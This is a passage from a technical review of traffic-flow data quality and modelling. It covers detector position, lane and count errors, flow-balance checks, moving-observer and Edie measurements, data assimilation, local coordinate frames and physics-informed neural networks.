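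A forecaster can learn the three-minute delay from the readings without knowing the distance. Distance usually enters the model only through the adjacency matrix, where an error of 300 metres has little effect. *From XXLTraffic to EvoXXLTraffic* (Yin, Xue and colleagues, 2026) uses DCRNN's formula for link strength, with the scale σ set to the standard deviation of the distances between sensors in a whole district. If σ is 20 km, correcting the distance from 1.0 to 0.7 km changes the link strength from 0.9975 to 0.9988. Some forecasters, such as *PatchSTG* (2026), use each sensor's latitude and longitude directly. A wrong position is the same in every training example, so the network can learn to compensate for it.

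An estimator needs the correct distance. If 300 more vehicles per hour enter the 0.7 km stretch than leave it, density rises by 429 vehicles per kilometre each hour, but the conservation law applied to the listed 1.0 km gives a rise of only 300. The estimator then cannot match both the flows and the densities inferred from occupancy. The wrong distance can also distort the fundamental diagram. With the free speed and capacity of the earlier triangular diagram, the listed distance gives a wave speed of 20 km/h and a jam density of 120 vehicles per kilometre, while the true distance gives 14 km/h and 163 vehicles per kilometre. A model that fitted its diagram to the listed distance would underestimate the number of vehicles the road can hold by about a quarter.

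Ji and colleagues may have found a misplaced detector in the field. They reconstructed speeds from radar detectors about 480 metres apart and compared the result with a detailed record of actual speeds along 6.8 km of the same road. The reconstruction was generally most accurate near the detectors, but at one of them the average error was higher. Few roads have a speed record detailed enough to reveal such a discrepancy. They suggest that the detector may be wrongly configured or misaligned in space or time, but they did not confirm this, and the comparison covers one lane on one morning in July 2024.

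Errors in the map have similar effects. In *An Open-Source Tool for Reproducible Freeway Network Extraction from OpenStreetMap*, Miller and Wu (2026) extracted 360 miles of freeway in Orange County, California, from OpenStreetMap and checked them against aerial photographs. They found 20 wrong lane counts and three ramps they had to add or delete. More often, the map slightly misplaced the point where a ramp joined or left the freeway. Miller and Wu consider the map accurate enough for many freeway studies because a simulation only has to assign each ramp to the right section of road.

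A small offset matters if it puts a ramp on the wrong side of a detector. Suppose 600 vehicles per hour join just upstream of a detector, but the map puts the ramp just downstream. A conservation calculation then counts these vehicles twice, once at the detector and once at the ramp. At that rate, an empty three-lane kilometre that can hold 360 vehicles would appear full after 36 minutes.

### Wrong order and wrong direction

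If four detectors are 0.8 km apart and the archive swaps the recorded positions of the middle two, a wave moving upstream will appear to change speed and direction. At 20 km/h, the wave reaches a new detector every 2.4 minutes. On the recorded positions, it appears to jump 1.6 km upstream at 40 km/h, move back downstream at 20 km/h, then jump upstream again at 40 km/h. An estimator based on the triangular diagram used earlier cannot reproduce this pattern, because nothing in that diagram can travel upstream faster than 20 km/h. A forecaster can, because it only has to learn the order in which the sensors' readings change.

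If there are no ramps, the swap does not show up in daily totals, since the same vehicles pass all four detectors. With an on-ramp between the swapped pair, the recorded flow after the ramp is too low by twice the ramp's flow. For example, if 4,000 vehicles per hour approach the ramp and 600 join, the swapped records show 4,600 before the ramp and 4,000 after it. Adding the 600 joining vehicles to the recorded 4,600 gives an expected flow of 5,200 after the ramp, which is 1,200 more than recorded.

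A detector assigned to the wrong direction has the wrong daily pattern, such as an evening peak on a road that is busiest in the morning. A forecaster that receives the sensor's identity and the time of day can learn this pattern as easily as the right one. But in a conservation calculation, the difference in flow between the two directions becomes an error. If 1,800 vehicles per hour drive into the city and 1,000 drive out, 800 vehicles seem to vanish or appear every hour. Many commuters make the return trip later, so the daily totals may still look roughly balanced.

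Graphs built from sensor coordinates obscure the direction of travel even when the records are correct. Detectors on opposite sides of a freeway are only metres apart, so the graph links them strongly although no vehicle drives from one to the other. Yin, Xue and colleagues state that their graphs represent proximity and contain no information about direction or road connections. Nobody appears to have published how often archives list detectors in the wrong order or direction.

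### Wrong lane type

The evidence on lane labels is better. California's carpool lanes (high-occupancy vehicle, or HOV, lanes) have their own detectors beside those in the ordinary lanes. If someone connects a detector to the wrong terminal in the roadside controller, the archive swaps the carpool lane's readings with those of an ordinary lane.

Suppose four ordinary lanes carry 1,500 vehicles per hour each and the carpool lane carries 900. If the carpool lane's label is swapped with an ordinary lane's, the recorded total for the ordinary lanes falls from 6,000 to 5,400, or by 10%. At two in the morning, with 200 vehicles per hour in each ordinary lane and almost none in the carpool lane, the same swap lowers the total from 800 to about 600, or by about 25%. The total across all five lanes is unaffected, but a model trained only on the ordinary lanes learns a daily pattern that comes partly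 from the carpool lane.

*Potential Erroneous Degradation of High Occupancy Vehicle (HOV) Facilities* (2022), a short summary by California's transport department (Caltrans) of research at Berkeley, reports that about 8–9% of carpool detectors in the facilities studied were misconfigured. That figure comes from work done before the summarised project. One earlier study, in 2016, found five misconfigured detectors along 32 lane-miles of carpool lanes on Interstate 210. Two years after these were corrected, a contractor working on the same road misconfigured six detectors.

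The full report of the same name, by Fournier, Farid and Patire (2021), gives a lower rate for the whole Los Angeles district. The district had 866 carpool detectors, but only 314 had enough usable data in the December 2020 week studied. The report's two detection methods flagged 29 of the 314. Fournier and colleagues inspected the readings and classed nine as clear label swaps, eight as probable misconfigurations, seven as corrupted data and five as false alarms. They conclude that about 3–5% of the detectors were misconfigured. This estimate covers more roads than the 8–9%, but it leaves out nearly two-thirds of the detectors and any errors that both methods missed.

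Such errors can change decisions. Federal rules class a carpool lane as degraded if its average rush-hour speed falls below 45 mph too often. Data from a mislabelled detector showed one carpool lane below that speed during the evening peak on 87% of days. After Fournier and colleagues corrected the label, the figure fell to zero.

### Miscounting

Detectors in the right place and lane still miscount. For example, they can pick up vehicles in the next lane, miss motorcycles or count a long vehicle more than once, according to Caltrans' *Improving Transportation Information Resilience* (2020). De Souza's *Freeway Loop Detector Data Reconciliation Based on Vehicle Conservation* (2019) gives a typical error of around 3% for properly working loops.

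Suppose a lane carries 1,500 vehicles per hour and the downstream detector misses 2% of them. The computed number of vehicles between the detectors then grows by 30 every hour, even if the true number stays at 15. If the detectors are one kilometre apart, the computed density reaches the jam density of the earlier example, 120 vehicles per kilometre, after three and a half hours. If the downstream detector instead counts 2% too many, the computed number of vehicles falls below zero after half an hour.

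Random miscounts cause much smaller errors because they mostly cancel out. If a detector misses 2% of vehicles at random and counts another 2% twice, the typical error after the same four hours and 6,000 vehicles is about 15 vehicles.

De Souza reports that when Oh and Yeo used PeMS counts to study several Californian bottlenecks in 2012, accumulated error made the computed number of vehicles between detectors impossible in every case. Some values were negative, and others implied densities far above jam density. At de Souza's own site on US-101, the counts upstream of a bottleneck, including its on-ramp, exceeded those downstream by about 5% on most days of 2018. At 1,500 vehicles per hour per lane, a 5% mismatch adds 75 nonexistent vehicles per lane to the computed number every hour.

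These errors are hard to notice in a forecasting benchmark because a 2% undercount is small compared with typical forecast errors and accumulates only when someone subtracts one detector's counts from another's.

### Sensor networks that change over the years

Most benchmarks use a fixed set of sensors over a few months. Yin, Xue and colleagues built EvoXXLTraffic, a dataset of yearly sensor lists from nine Californian districts, going back as far as 1999. The largest growth was about 95-fold, in a district that went from 6 sensors in 2005 to 572 in 2025. Another grew from 3,215 in 2001 to 4,888. *EvoST* (2026) uses this growth to argue that forecasting models must adapt to changing sensor sets.

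In a graph-based model, a new sensor changes the apparent road network even if the roads are the same. The σ in the formula for link strength also changes each year with the distances between sensors, so the link between two old detectors can change strength even if neither has moved. The lists do not record why a sensor appears or disappears. The dataset matches sensors across years by identification number, and Yin, Xue and colleagues have not verified whether any detectors moved or PeMS reused any numbers. If a detector moves but keeps its number, a model that has learned a daily pattern for that number will apply it to a different stretch of road.

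When a sensor's position is missing, the dataset gives it the average coordinates of the others, so all sensors without a position in a given year get the same location and look like close neighbours. This affects less than 1% of the yearly entries in the Bay Area district. A larger problem there is that 30% of entries use coordinates from a later date than the sensor list.

To test how much this matters, Yin, Xue and colleagues retrained one forecaster using only coordinates available at the time, and removed the links of any sensor without them. The average error rose by 2.7% for all sensors and by 11.4% for those new to the list. But the experiment changed both the dates of the coordinates and the treatment of missing ones. It also used only four snapshots of the coordinates, which left 1,898 of 2,750 sensors without a position at the start of 2014. The higher error may therefore come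 mostly from the lost links, and is little evidence of how much harm wrong positions do.

A separate test compared forecasters trained on every sensor in a district with forecasters trained only on the sensors present in every year from 2018 to 2025. Average error at these long-lived sensors differed by less than 1% in either direction, so the extra sensors, which numbered 332 in one district by 2025, gave no consistent benefit. This fits the earlier evidence that forecasters gain little from other sensors.

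### How to find faulty detectors

PeMS originally checked each detector separately, using a whole day of its readings. Bickel and colleagues point out that such checks never flag an otherwise good detector with a moderate number of bad readings, and that some errors appear only when one compares neighbouring detectors.

In *Detecting Traffic Sensor Malfunctions Through Lane-to-Lane Correlation Analysis*, Hong and Jin (2025) compare lanes by dividing the standard deviation of flow or density across them by the mean. They use detailed vehicle tracks to establish a normal range for this ratio, then look for detectors on California's State Route 91 where the ratio falls outside that range. The method assumes ordinary lanes with similar traffic. It also cannot detect an error shared by all lanes, because missing 2% of vehicles in every lane leaves the ratio unchanged.

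Fournier and colleagues compared carpool detectors with the detectors in adjacent lanes and with the next carpool detectors upstream and downstream. Their most useful clue was flow between 1 and 3 a.m., when carpool lanes are nearly empty. If the lane labeled as carpool is busy then and the lane next to it is empty, someone has probably swapped the labels.

The main check for miscounts is flow balance, which compares the number of vehicles entering a stretch or junction with the number leaving. Over five minutes the two can differ because a queue is growing, so researchers often use daily totals. On a road with 30,000 vehicles a day, 100 vehicles left on the stretch at midnight cause an imbalance of 0.3%, much less than a 2% miscount. *Networked sensor data error estimation* (Yang, Yang and Fan, 2019) uses shorter periods, such as an hour, and treats the remaining imbalance as random error.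 The shorter periods give more observations from which to estimate each detector's bias.

### Why one imbalance does not identify the faulty detector

If an upstream detector counts 1,500 vehicles and the next one counts 1,470, the downstream detector may have missed 30 or the upstream one may have counted 30 too many. An exit missing from the map would produce the same numbers. *Estimating erratic measurement errors in network-wide traffic flow via virtual balance sensors* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats each junction as a sensor that reports only whether flows balance. An imbalance shows that some count is wrong but not which, so the method combines results from many junctions and periods to estimate how likely each detector is to be in error.

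A third detector on the same stretch can help identify which one is wrong. If the three count 1,500, 1,470 and 1,500 vehicles, the middle one is probably at fault, assuming that two detectors are unlikely to make the same mistake. More detectors do not always identify the error, though. *ℓ1-minimization method for link flow correction* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a small network in which two roads carrying 300 and 200 vehicles merge. The traffic then splits over two routes, with 300 vehicles on one and 200 on the other, and rejoins on a final road carrying 500.

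If the detector on the final road reads 600 but the entry roads total 500 and so do the two middle routes, the final detector must be wrong. Yin, Sun and colleagues find the correct value by choosing flows that balance at every junction while changing the readings as little as possible in total. But if the first entry road reads 400 instead of 300, the balance shows only that the two entry readings together are 100 too high. The method cannot determine which one is wrong, because shifting vehicles from one entry road to the other changes nothing downstream.

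Flow balance cannot reveal an error that every detector shares. If all of them miss 2% of vehicles, the counts still balance at every junction. Yang and colleagues show that the balance equations alone have no unique, meaningful solution for the biases, so some detectors must be known to be accurate, for example because technicians have recently calibrated them.

De Souza's correction method also depends on a reference detector. It estimates a bias for every other detector and adjusts the counts as little as possible, while keeping the number of vehicles on each stretch within limits inferred from occupancy. In a simulation with artificial miscounts, the corrected total flow at the station just before the bottleneck was within about 0.2% of the truth in all 20 runs, and the number of vehicles on the road was off by about 10% on average. But the simulated reference detector had no bias, as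 the method assumes. On the real road, de Souza chose a reference detector because its counts agreed with those of the next detector, but both could have been wrong by the same amount.

### Whether a forecaster can absorb a constant bias

Many forecasters learn a set of numbers for each sensor, called an embedding, alongside the weights they share across sensors. In principle, this lets them absorb a constant bias. Suppose the best forecast of the true flow at sensor i is a weighted sum of the true flows at all sensors, with weight aᵢⱼ on sensor j. If each sensor j reports cⱼ times the true flow, the best forecast of sensor i's reading uses the weights

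aᵢⱼ × cᵢ / cⱼ.

When a detector misses 2% of vehicles, a network that can adjust its weights for each sensor loses no relative accuracy there, and its absolute error falls by 2% because the numbers are 2% smaller. The forecast inflow and outflow still differ by 30 vehicles an hour because of the undercount. Forcing the model to conserve vehicles would only move the discrepancy elsewhere, for instance into the forecasts at accurate detectors.

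The same reasoning applies to errors that vary predictably. A swapped carpool lane has a different percentage error at night than in the rush hour, but a network that receives the sensor's identity and the time of day can learn that too. The network cannot distinguish a bias from a real local feature, such as an exit missing from the map, and its training does not reward the distinction.

Direct evidence is lacking on whether forecasters absorb detector bias. Yin, Xue and colleagues included in their comparison a forecaster, EAC, that adds a learned offset to each station's input, but they did not test whether the offset absorbs this bias. A simple experiment would be to multiply one detector's readings by 0.98 in both the training and test data, then compare the forecast error and vehicle balance with those of the original model.

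The learned bias becomes a forecasting error when someone repairs the detector. A model trained before the repair will keep predicting 2% too few vehicles, or the daily pattern of the wrong lane, until it is retrained. An operator who looks only at forecast accuracy could mistake the repair for a fault.

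## Reference frames of detectors, vehicles and maps

A detector measures traffic from one fixed point on the road, while a phone or GPS unit in a car measures it from a point that moves with the traffic. Xia, Cochrane and colleagues (2016), in *Assimilating Eulerian and Lagrangian data in traffic-flow models*, call data from fixed locations Eulerian and data from moving cars Lagrangian. The two can differ for the same traffic without an error in either, so a model that pools them has to convert them first.

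Suppose a queue's tail stays in one place all afternoon. A detector upstream reads a steady 100 km/h, and a detector inside the queue reads a steady 20 km/h. A phone in a car that passes both records a sudden drop from 100 to 20 km/h. If a model treated the phone's readings as a series from one location, this drop would look like the onset of congestion. The speed v recorded by the phone changes at the rate ∂v/∂t + v ∂v/∂x, while the speed recorded by a detector changes at the rate ∂v/∂t, which is zero here.

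### Flow past a moving observer

Let an observer travel at speed c through traffic with density k and speed v. As at the moving shock described earlier, the flow past the observer is the density times the relative speed:

q′ = k(v − c) = q − ck.

Congested traffic with a density of 60 vehicles per kilometre and a flow of 1,200 vehicles per hour moves at 20 km/h. An observer driving with it at the same speed meets no net flow, because 1,200 − 20 × 60 = 0. An observer driving at 20 km/h in the opposite direction, on the other carriageway, has c = −20 and meets 2,400 vehicles per hour. The density is 60 vehicles per kilometre in every case.

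The net flow past the observer is zero because the observer overtakes as many vehicles as overtake it. If half the vehicles on the road travel at 30 km/h and half at 10 km/h, the flow past a fixed point is still 1,200 vehicles per hour. Each hour, 300 vehicles overtake the observer and the observer overtakes 300 others.

Conservation keeps its form for a moving observer. Measure position from the observer, as x′ = x − ct. At a fixed x′, density changes at the rate ∂k/∂t + c ∂k/∂x. Replacing ∂k/∂t with −∂q/∂x turns this into −∂(q − ck)/∂x, so

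∂k/∂t + ∂q′/∂x′ = 0,

where the time derivative is now taken at fixed x′. In other words, the number of vehicles between two moving observers changes only when vehicles pass one of them.

The fundamental diagram changes with the observer's speed. If a fixed detector measures q = Q(k), an observer moving at speed c measures q′ = Q(k) − ck. For an observer at 20 km/h, the triangular diagram used earlier peaks at 1,600 vehicles per hour instead of 2,000. The measured flow falls to zero at 60 vehicles per kilometre and reaches −2,400 vehicles per hour at the jam density, where the observer would pass 2,400 standing vehicles an hour.

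A flow of 1,200 measured by this observer corresponds to a density of 15 or 30 vehicles per kilometre, but the fixed detector's diagram would give 12 or 60 for the same number. A network that learned the relation from fixed detectors could therefore estimate twice the true density of congested traffic if given unconverted counts from a moving car. *Estimating the fundamental diagram using moving observers*, by van Erp, Thoen and colleagues, proposes a method for finding the diagram itself from such measurements.

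### Averages at a point and along a road

Using the plain average of the speeds at a detector causes a related error, because q = kv requires the space-mean speed. In steady traffic, the space-mean speed is the harmonic mean of the detector speeds, which is one divided by the average of 1/v. If half the vehicles counted travel at 100 km/h and half at 50 km/h, the plain average is 75 km/h and the harmonic mean is 66.7 km/h. At a flow of 1,500 vehicles per hour, the plain average gives a density of 20 vehicles per kilometre instead of the true 22.5.

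The plain average at a point is called the time-mean speed. *Microscopic and macroscopic traffic flow variables*, a chapter of TU Delft lecture notes, derives its relation to the space-mean speed:

time-mean speed = space-mean speed + (variance of speeds on the road) / space-mean speed.

In free traffic with a space-mean speed of 110 km/h and a standard deviation of 15 km/h, the time-mean speed is 112 km/h, so the difference hardly matters. In congestion, with a space-mean speed of 10 km/h and a standard deviation of 12 km/h, the time-mean speed is 24 km/h. On the triangular diagram, traffic at 10 km/h has a flow of 800 vehicles per hour and a density of 80 vehicles per kilometre. Dividing 800 by 24 gives a density of 33 vehicles per kilometre, so a model trained on densities computed this way would underestimate the density of jams by more than half.

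Density inferred from occupancy avoids this problem because a slow vehicle covers the loop for longer and so counts for more. The error arises when detectors measure each vehicle's speed, as paired loops do, and the archive stores the arithmetic mean of those speeds.

Phones that report at regular time intervals also give slow vehicles more weight. A vehicle at 50 km/h takes twice as long to cross a stretch as one at 100 km/h, so it sends twice as many reports. In the example with equal numbers of each, the average reported speed is (100 + 50 + 50)/3, or 66.7 km/h. The detector's average and the phones' average differ by about 8 km/h even though every speed is correct.

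The same weighting affects any property linked to speed. In an example from the TU Delft chapter, trucks travel at 80 km/h and cars at 120 km/h. If 10% of the vehicles passing a detector are trucks, trucks make up 14.3% of the vehicles on the road.

### Edie's definitions

The traffic researcher Leslie Edie defined flow and density over an area of space and time, which makes the definitions usable for both detectors and vehicles. On a plot of position against time, choose any region and call its area A, in kilometre-hours. Add up the distance that all vehicles travel inside the region and the time they spend there. Then

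q = total distance / A,
k = total time / A,
v = total distance / total time.

Half a kilometre of road observed for six minutes covers an area of 0.05 kilometre-hours. If the mixed traffic above is steady, the travel in that area is equivalent to 150 vehicles each crossing the whole stretch, for a total of 75 km. The fast half spend 0.375 hours there in total and the slow half 0.75 hours. The flow is therefore 75/0.05 = 1,500 vehicles per hour and the density is 1.125/0.05 = 22.5 vehicles per kilometre. The speed is total distance divided by total time, 75/1.125 = 66.7 km/h, so there is no need to choose between kinds of average.

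If the region covers a very short stretch of road, the first formula becomes a detector's count per hour. If it covers a very short time, the second becomes the number of vehicles in a photograph divided by the length of road shown.

The definitions require data from every vehicle. If only 5% of vehicles carry a phone and those vehicles are typical, the recorded distance and time are both 5% of the true totals. The calculated speed is still 66.7 km/h, but the calculated density is only 1.1 vehicles per kilometre. Correcting the density requires the share of vehicles with phones, which a fixed detector can supply by counting every vehicle that passes.

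The choice of region also affects the measured density and flow. Suppose half of a rectangle covers free traffic, with 15 vehicles per kilometre and 1,500 vehicles per hour, and the other half covers a queue, with 60 vehicles per kilometre and 1,200 vehicles per hour. The average density is 37.5 vehicles per kilometre and the average flow is 1,350 vehicles per hour. The triangular diagram gives a flow of 1,650 at that density, so the average lies below the curve although both halves lie on it. *Constructing the fundamental diagrams of traffic flow from large-scale vehicle trajectory data* (2025) reduces this mixing by using parallelograms within which vehicles travel at nearly the same speed.

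### Combining detector and vehicle data

Data assimilation runs a traffic model forward and repeatedly corrects it with new observations. Detector readings fit easily into a model of density, because the model predicts density and flow at the detector's location. A GPS reading gives a car's position and speed but no density to compare with the prediction. Xia and colleagues solve this by adding the equipped cars to the LWR model. Each car at position p moves at the speed that the model assigns to the density there:

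dp/dt = V(k(p, t)).

The model now predicts car positions, which can be compared with GPS data. If a car has not travelled as far as predicted, the density along its path was probably higher than in the model. One method, the ensemble Kalman filter, calculates the correction by running 30 copies of the model from different starting densities and using the correlations between car positions and densities across the copies.

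Xia and colleagues tested this on a simulated 50-mile ring road with a traffic light, eight detectors and 15 GPS cars. After three hours, the density error was 1–2% of the maximum density with detectors, GPS or both, compared with more than 7% without observations. In a second test without the traffic light, the filter's error approached 3.5% with only GPS positions and 0.4% with only GPS speeds, which the simulation assumed to be more precise.

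These conditions were favourable because the same equations and parameters generated both the true traffic and the estimates. The method also assumes that detector errors average to zero, so it does not account for a detector that consistently misses 2% of vehicles.

Duret and Yuan (2017), in *Traffic state estimation based on Eulerian and Lagrangian observations*, instead rewrite the LWR model in coordinates that suit both sources. They number the vehicles and calculate T(n, x), the time at which vehicle n passes position x. The headway h, or time between successive vehicles, is ∂T/∂n, and the pace, or time taken per kilometre, is ∂T/∂x. The argument used earlier for the vehicle count N(x, t) then gives

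∂h/∂x = ∂(pace)/∂n.

When traffic is described by vehicle number and position, conservation of vehicles means that the time gap between successive drivers changes with distance at a rate equal to the difference in their paces. If one driver takes 36 seconds per kilometre and the driver behind takes 37, the time gap between them grows by one second per kilometre. The fundamental diagram becomes a relation between headway and pace.

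A detector records when many vehicles pass one position x, while a phone records when one vehicle passes several positions. The phone data do not include the vehicle's number n, because a phone does not count the vehicles ahead. Duret and Yuan therefore first use detector data to correct how many vehicles pass in the model and when. They then estimate the number of each vehicle carrying a phone from the model's counts upstream and downstream, and use the vehicle's track to correct travel times between detectors.

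The method was tested in simulations where 10% of vehicles reported their positions. The table gives the root mean square error in travel time during congestion, in seconds.

| Simulated road | Model only | With detectors | With vehicles | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lane | 229 | 58 | 28 | 28 |
| Three lanes with ramps, cars only | 72 | 57 | 25 | 25 |
| Three lanes with ramps, 10% trucks | 234 | 117 | 112 | 109 |

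Detectors added little once vehicle data were available. For the three-lane tests, Duret and Yuan attribute this to a starting estimate of demand that was already close to the truth, and they expect detectors to help more when that estimate is less accurate. The method's coordinates number the vehicles, which works only if they stay in order, but the simulated trucks got stuck in the right-hand lane while cars overtook them. The method therefore treated a delayed truck as if every vehicle behind it were delayed too.

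Neural networks can use vehicle tracks in a similar way. In *Second Order Physics-Informed Learning of Road Density using Probe Vehicles*, Betancur Giraldo, Mårtensson and Barreau (2026) train a network to output density and speed at any fixed position and time. They treat each vehicle's track as samples of both, and compare the network's output with the vehicle's measurements at each point along it. This "micro-macro" coupling requires no conversion of flow, because density and speed over the ground at a given place and time are the same however the observer is moving.

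It requires vehicles that can measure density, and GPS alone is not enough for that. The probe vehicles in *ON-Traffic* (2025) also measure the distance to other vehicles, from which density can be estimated. A typical spacing of 25 metres implies 40 vehicles per kilometre.

On a simulated ring road, Betancur Giraldo and colleagues obtained a relative density error of 0.147 with the LWR model and 0.127 with ARZ once traffic had settled. With disturbances, the errors were 0.376 and 0.264, although ARZ was not consistently better across repeated runs. They used no fixed detectors, so the experiment shows how to bring vehicle data into a road-based model but not how much combining vehicle and detector data would help.

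*Distributed Traffic State Estimation in V2X-Enabled Connected Vehicle Networks* (2025) does combine them, using a Kalman filter distributed across vehicles and roadside sensors that exchange estimates. Tests with real vehicle tracks and on highways with ramps remain future work.

### Clock offsets

Combining sources also requires a common clock. Suppose a downstream detector's clock is one minute behind the upstream detector's. In steady traffic, the computed change in the number of vehicles between them is still correct. If the flow past both rises from 1,200 to 1,800 vehicles per hour, the computed number is then off by 600/60 = 10 vehicles. This error stops growing when the flow stops changing, unlike the error from a constant undercount.

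In vehicle data, a clock error of ten seconds misplaces a car travelling at 100 km/h by about 280 metres. Even with correct clocks, a detector's count can be misplaced because the counted cars move on during the counting interval. For one-minute updates, Xia and colleagues therefore centre each detector's correction 0.35 miles downstream of the detector, and they apply no such shift to GPS. A car covers 0.35 miles in a minute at 21 mph but 1.25 miles at 75 mph, so a fixed shift suits only one speed.

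### Road distance and map coordinates

In the traffic equations, x is distance along the road in the direction of travel, but GPS reports latitude and longitude. Around a quarter-circle bend with a radius of one kilometre, the road is 1.57 km long and the straight line between its ends is 1.41 km. A speed calculated from the straight line would be 10% too low.

The direction in which position is measured also matters. If an archive measures positions from the southern end of a freeway, northbound queues grow toward lower numbers and southbound queues toward higher ones. A model that learned wave directions from northbound traffic would move southbound congestion the wrong way. Measuring position in the direction of travel on each carriageway prevents this.

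For models that predict the paths of individual vehicles and pedestrians, the problem is two-dimensional. If every training example comes from a junction whose main road runs north–south, a network can learn to associate high speed with north–south travel. That association fails at a junction whose main road runs east–west. *GContextFormer* (2025) warns that vehicle models may overfit to absolute positions and orientations.

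Kofinas, Nagaraja and Gavves (2021) proposed an earlier remedy in *Roto-translated Local Coordinate Frames For Interacting Dynamical Systems*. For each vehicle, they subtract its position from every position in the scene, then rotate the scene so that the vehicle's heading points along a standard axis. A car ten metres ahead then has the coordinates (10, 0) whichever way the road runs. The network predicts in this local frame, and a reverse rotation returns the prediction to the map frame.

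Ordinary data scaling can undo the benefit. If a site is 400 metres wide and 100 metres long, scaling each axis to run from 0 to 1 makes a ten-metre movement four times as large along the length as across the width. Kofinas and colleagues instead divide all positions and velocities by a single number. Their method had lower errors than the alternatives they tested on recordings from four German intersections, but this overall accuracy result does not isolate the effect of moving to a new site.

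Newer models use local frames in different ways. *Data-Driven Trajectory Prediction via Probabilistic Modes and Constrained Optimization* (2026) moves each track's first point to the origin and rotates the track to a reference direction. *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation* (2025) uses a separate frame for every vehicle and piece of the map, and gives the network their relative positions and headings. A single frame centred on one vehicle takes less computation, but according to *DRoPE* (2025), predictions get worse for vehicles farther from the centre.

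More direct tests move or rotate a scene after training. *Efficient Equivariant Transformer for Self-Driving Agent Modeling* (2026) rotated a driving scene by 90 degrees and shifted it by 100 metres. An ordinary transformer predicted different paths for the same traffic, while the predictions of the paper's equivariant model stayed consistent. In an equivariant model, rotating or shifting the input rotates or shifts the output in the same way. The comparison shows example paths, not an average error.

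*UPTor* (2025) reports a similar test on people walking around a robot at one site, in which the coordinates were randomly rotated and shifted by up to ten metres. Without a local frame, the model overfitted to the original coordinates and so predicted well in them. Adding a local frame made its results consistent across all the shifts and rotations.

*Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) reports errors on a simpler task, predicting how an object turns when pushed. An error of 1 is as bad as predicting no change. When the scene was rotated outside the range seen in training, the ordinary model's error rose from 0.77 to 2.33, while the equivariant model's stayed at 0.563. The ordinary model still predicted the pusher's own position well, with an error of 0.089, so an average over all outputs could have hidden the failure.

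Local frames do not always improve accuracy. *Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees* (2026) found that full equivariance did not necessarily improve predictions on standard pedestrian datasets. Kofinas and colleagues also saw smaller gains from local frames where absolute position matters, as on a basketball court. A road site can also have features whose absolute position matters, such as a bus stop on one corner, and a model used only at that site can benefit from learning where they are.

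## Adding traffic equations to the training loss

The training loss of a physics-informed neural network (PINN) adds a penalty for the residual of a traffic equation to the usual error at the sensors. A PINN for traffic usually takes only a position x and a time t as input, rather than a window of past readings, and returns the density at that point. It therefore describes one road over one period, such as a single morning, and researchers have to retrain it for the next.

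### From the network's output to a residual

The network is a smooth function of x and t, so software can calculate exact derivatives of its output by applying the chain rule through each layer in turn. This is called automatic differentiation. Putting the derivatives into the LWR model gives the residual

r = ∂k̂/∂t + Q′(k̂) ∂k̂/∂x,

where k̂ is the estimated density and Q′ is the slope of the fundamental diagram.

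Calculating r requires no measurement, so researchers can pick places and times all over the road, called collocation points. They train the network to reduce

loss = α × (average of (k̂ − k)² over the readings) + β × (average of r² over the collocation points).

The weights α and β set how much each part counts.

Suppose that at one collocation point the network gives a density of 60 vehicles per kilometre. Its derivatives show density rising by 10 vehicles per kilometre for each kilometre downstream, and by 500 vehicles per kilometre each hour. On the triangular diagram used earlier, the slope at this density is −20 km/h, so

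r = 500 − 20 × 10 = 300 vehicles per kilometre per hour.

Density should have been rising by only 200 vehicles per kilometre per hour. If the residual were the same along 0.8 kilometres of road for five minutes, the estimate would include 20 vehicles that never entered that stretch.

That reading of r assumes that the traffic lies on the diagram. If it does not, a correct density can also have a residual. The ARZ version tests conservation separately from the diagram. Its network outputs both density and speed, and the loss has two residuals. The first is

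r₁ = ∂k̂/∂t + ∂(k̂v̂)/∂x,

which contains no fundamental diagram and tests conservation alone. It can therefore have a larger weight than the second, which measures how far the output is from satisfying the ARZ speed equation given earlier. The loss also gains a term for errors in speed, and the network can learn the adjustment time τ during training.

The triangular diagram has a corner at the critical density, where its slope is undefined. Many PINNs instead use the Greenshields diagram, a parabola in which speed falls linearly with density, from the free speed to zero at the jam density. It is easy to differentiate but fits freeways poorly. With a free speed of 100 km/h and a jam density of 120 vehicles per kilometre, it gives a capacity of 3,000 vehicles per hour per lane instead of 2,000. In traffic moving at 20 km/h, it predicts that changes travel upstream at 60 km/h, three times the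 wave speed that Ji and colleagues measured near Nashville. The choice of diagram may matter less than these figures suggest, since Lazareva and Tarakanov got similar results with both.

### Learning the fundamental diagram

PINNs date from 2017, and researchers first used them to solve equations in fluid dynamics and other parts of physics. *Physics-Informed Deep Learning for Traffic State Estimation* (Shi, Mo and colleagues, 2021) applied them to freeways with fixed detectors. Its method assumed the form of the fundamental diagram and, in some tests, let the network learn the free speed and jam density. Later that year, *A Physics-Informed Deep Learning Paradigm for Traffic State and Fundamental Diagram Estimation* (Shi, Mo and colleagues, 2021) removed the assumed form. A second, smaller network takes the estimated density and returns a flow, which replaces Q in the residual.

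The second network can learn from density readings alone because changes in density travel at a speed equal to the slope of the diagram. When a change passes one detector and then the next, the residual is small along its path only if the curve has the right slope. The residual cannot determine the curve's height, because adding a constant to Q leaves the slope unchanged.

Both papers start with a simulated ring road where the true density is known everywhere. The table gives the relative error, which is the root mean square error in density divided by the root mean square density.

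| Detectors | LWR, form of diagram given | LWR, diagram learned | ARZ, diagram learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.601 | 0.602 | 0.511 |
| 3 | 0.049 | 0.033 | 0.225 |
| 4 | 0.040 | 0.013 | 0.049 |
| 5 | 0.039 | 0.005 | 0.052 |

Shi and colleagues say that errors below 0.06 can't be seen on a plot. By that standard, three detectors were enough for LWR and four for ARZ, though the same equations had generated the traffic the network was reconstructing.

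Shi and colleagues tested their models on real traffic using the NGSIM recordings, in which cameras tracked every vehicle on about 680 metres of US-101 in Los Angeles for 46 minutes in June 2005. They divided the road into 21 cells and treated some of them as detectors. With eight detectors, the error of their first PINN fell below 0.06. A plain neural network, a recurrent network and an extended Kalman filter based on LWR each needed at least twelve to reach that level.

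These conditions were easier than those an operator would face. Eight detectors on 680 metres are less than 100 metres apart, while Californian loops are usually half a mile (about 800 metres) apart. The error is measured over the whole road, including the cells whose readings the network was trained on. Each method's score is also the lowest error found in tuning, and identifying it requires the true densities, which an operator does not have.

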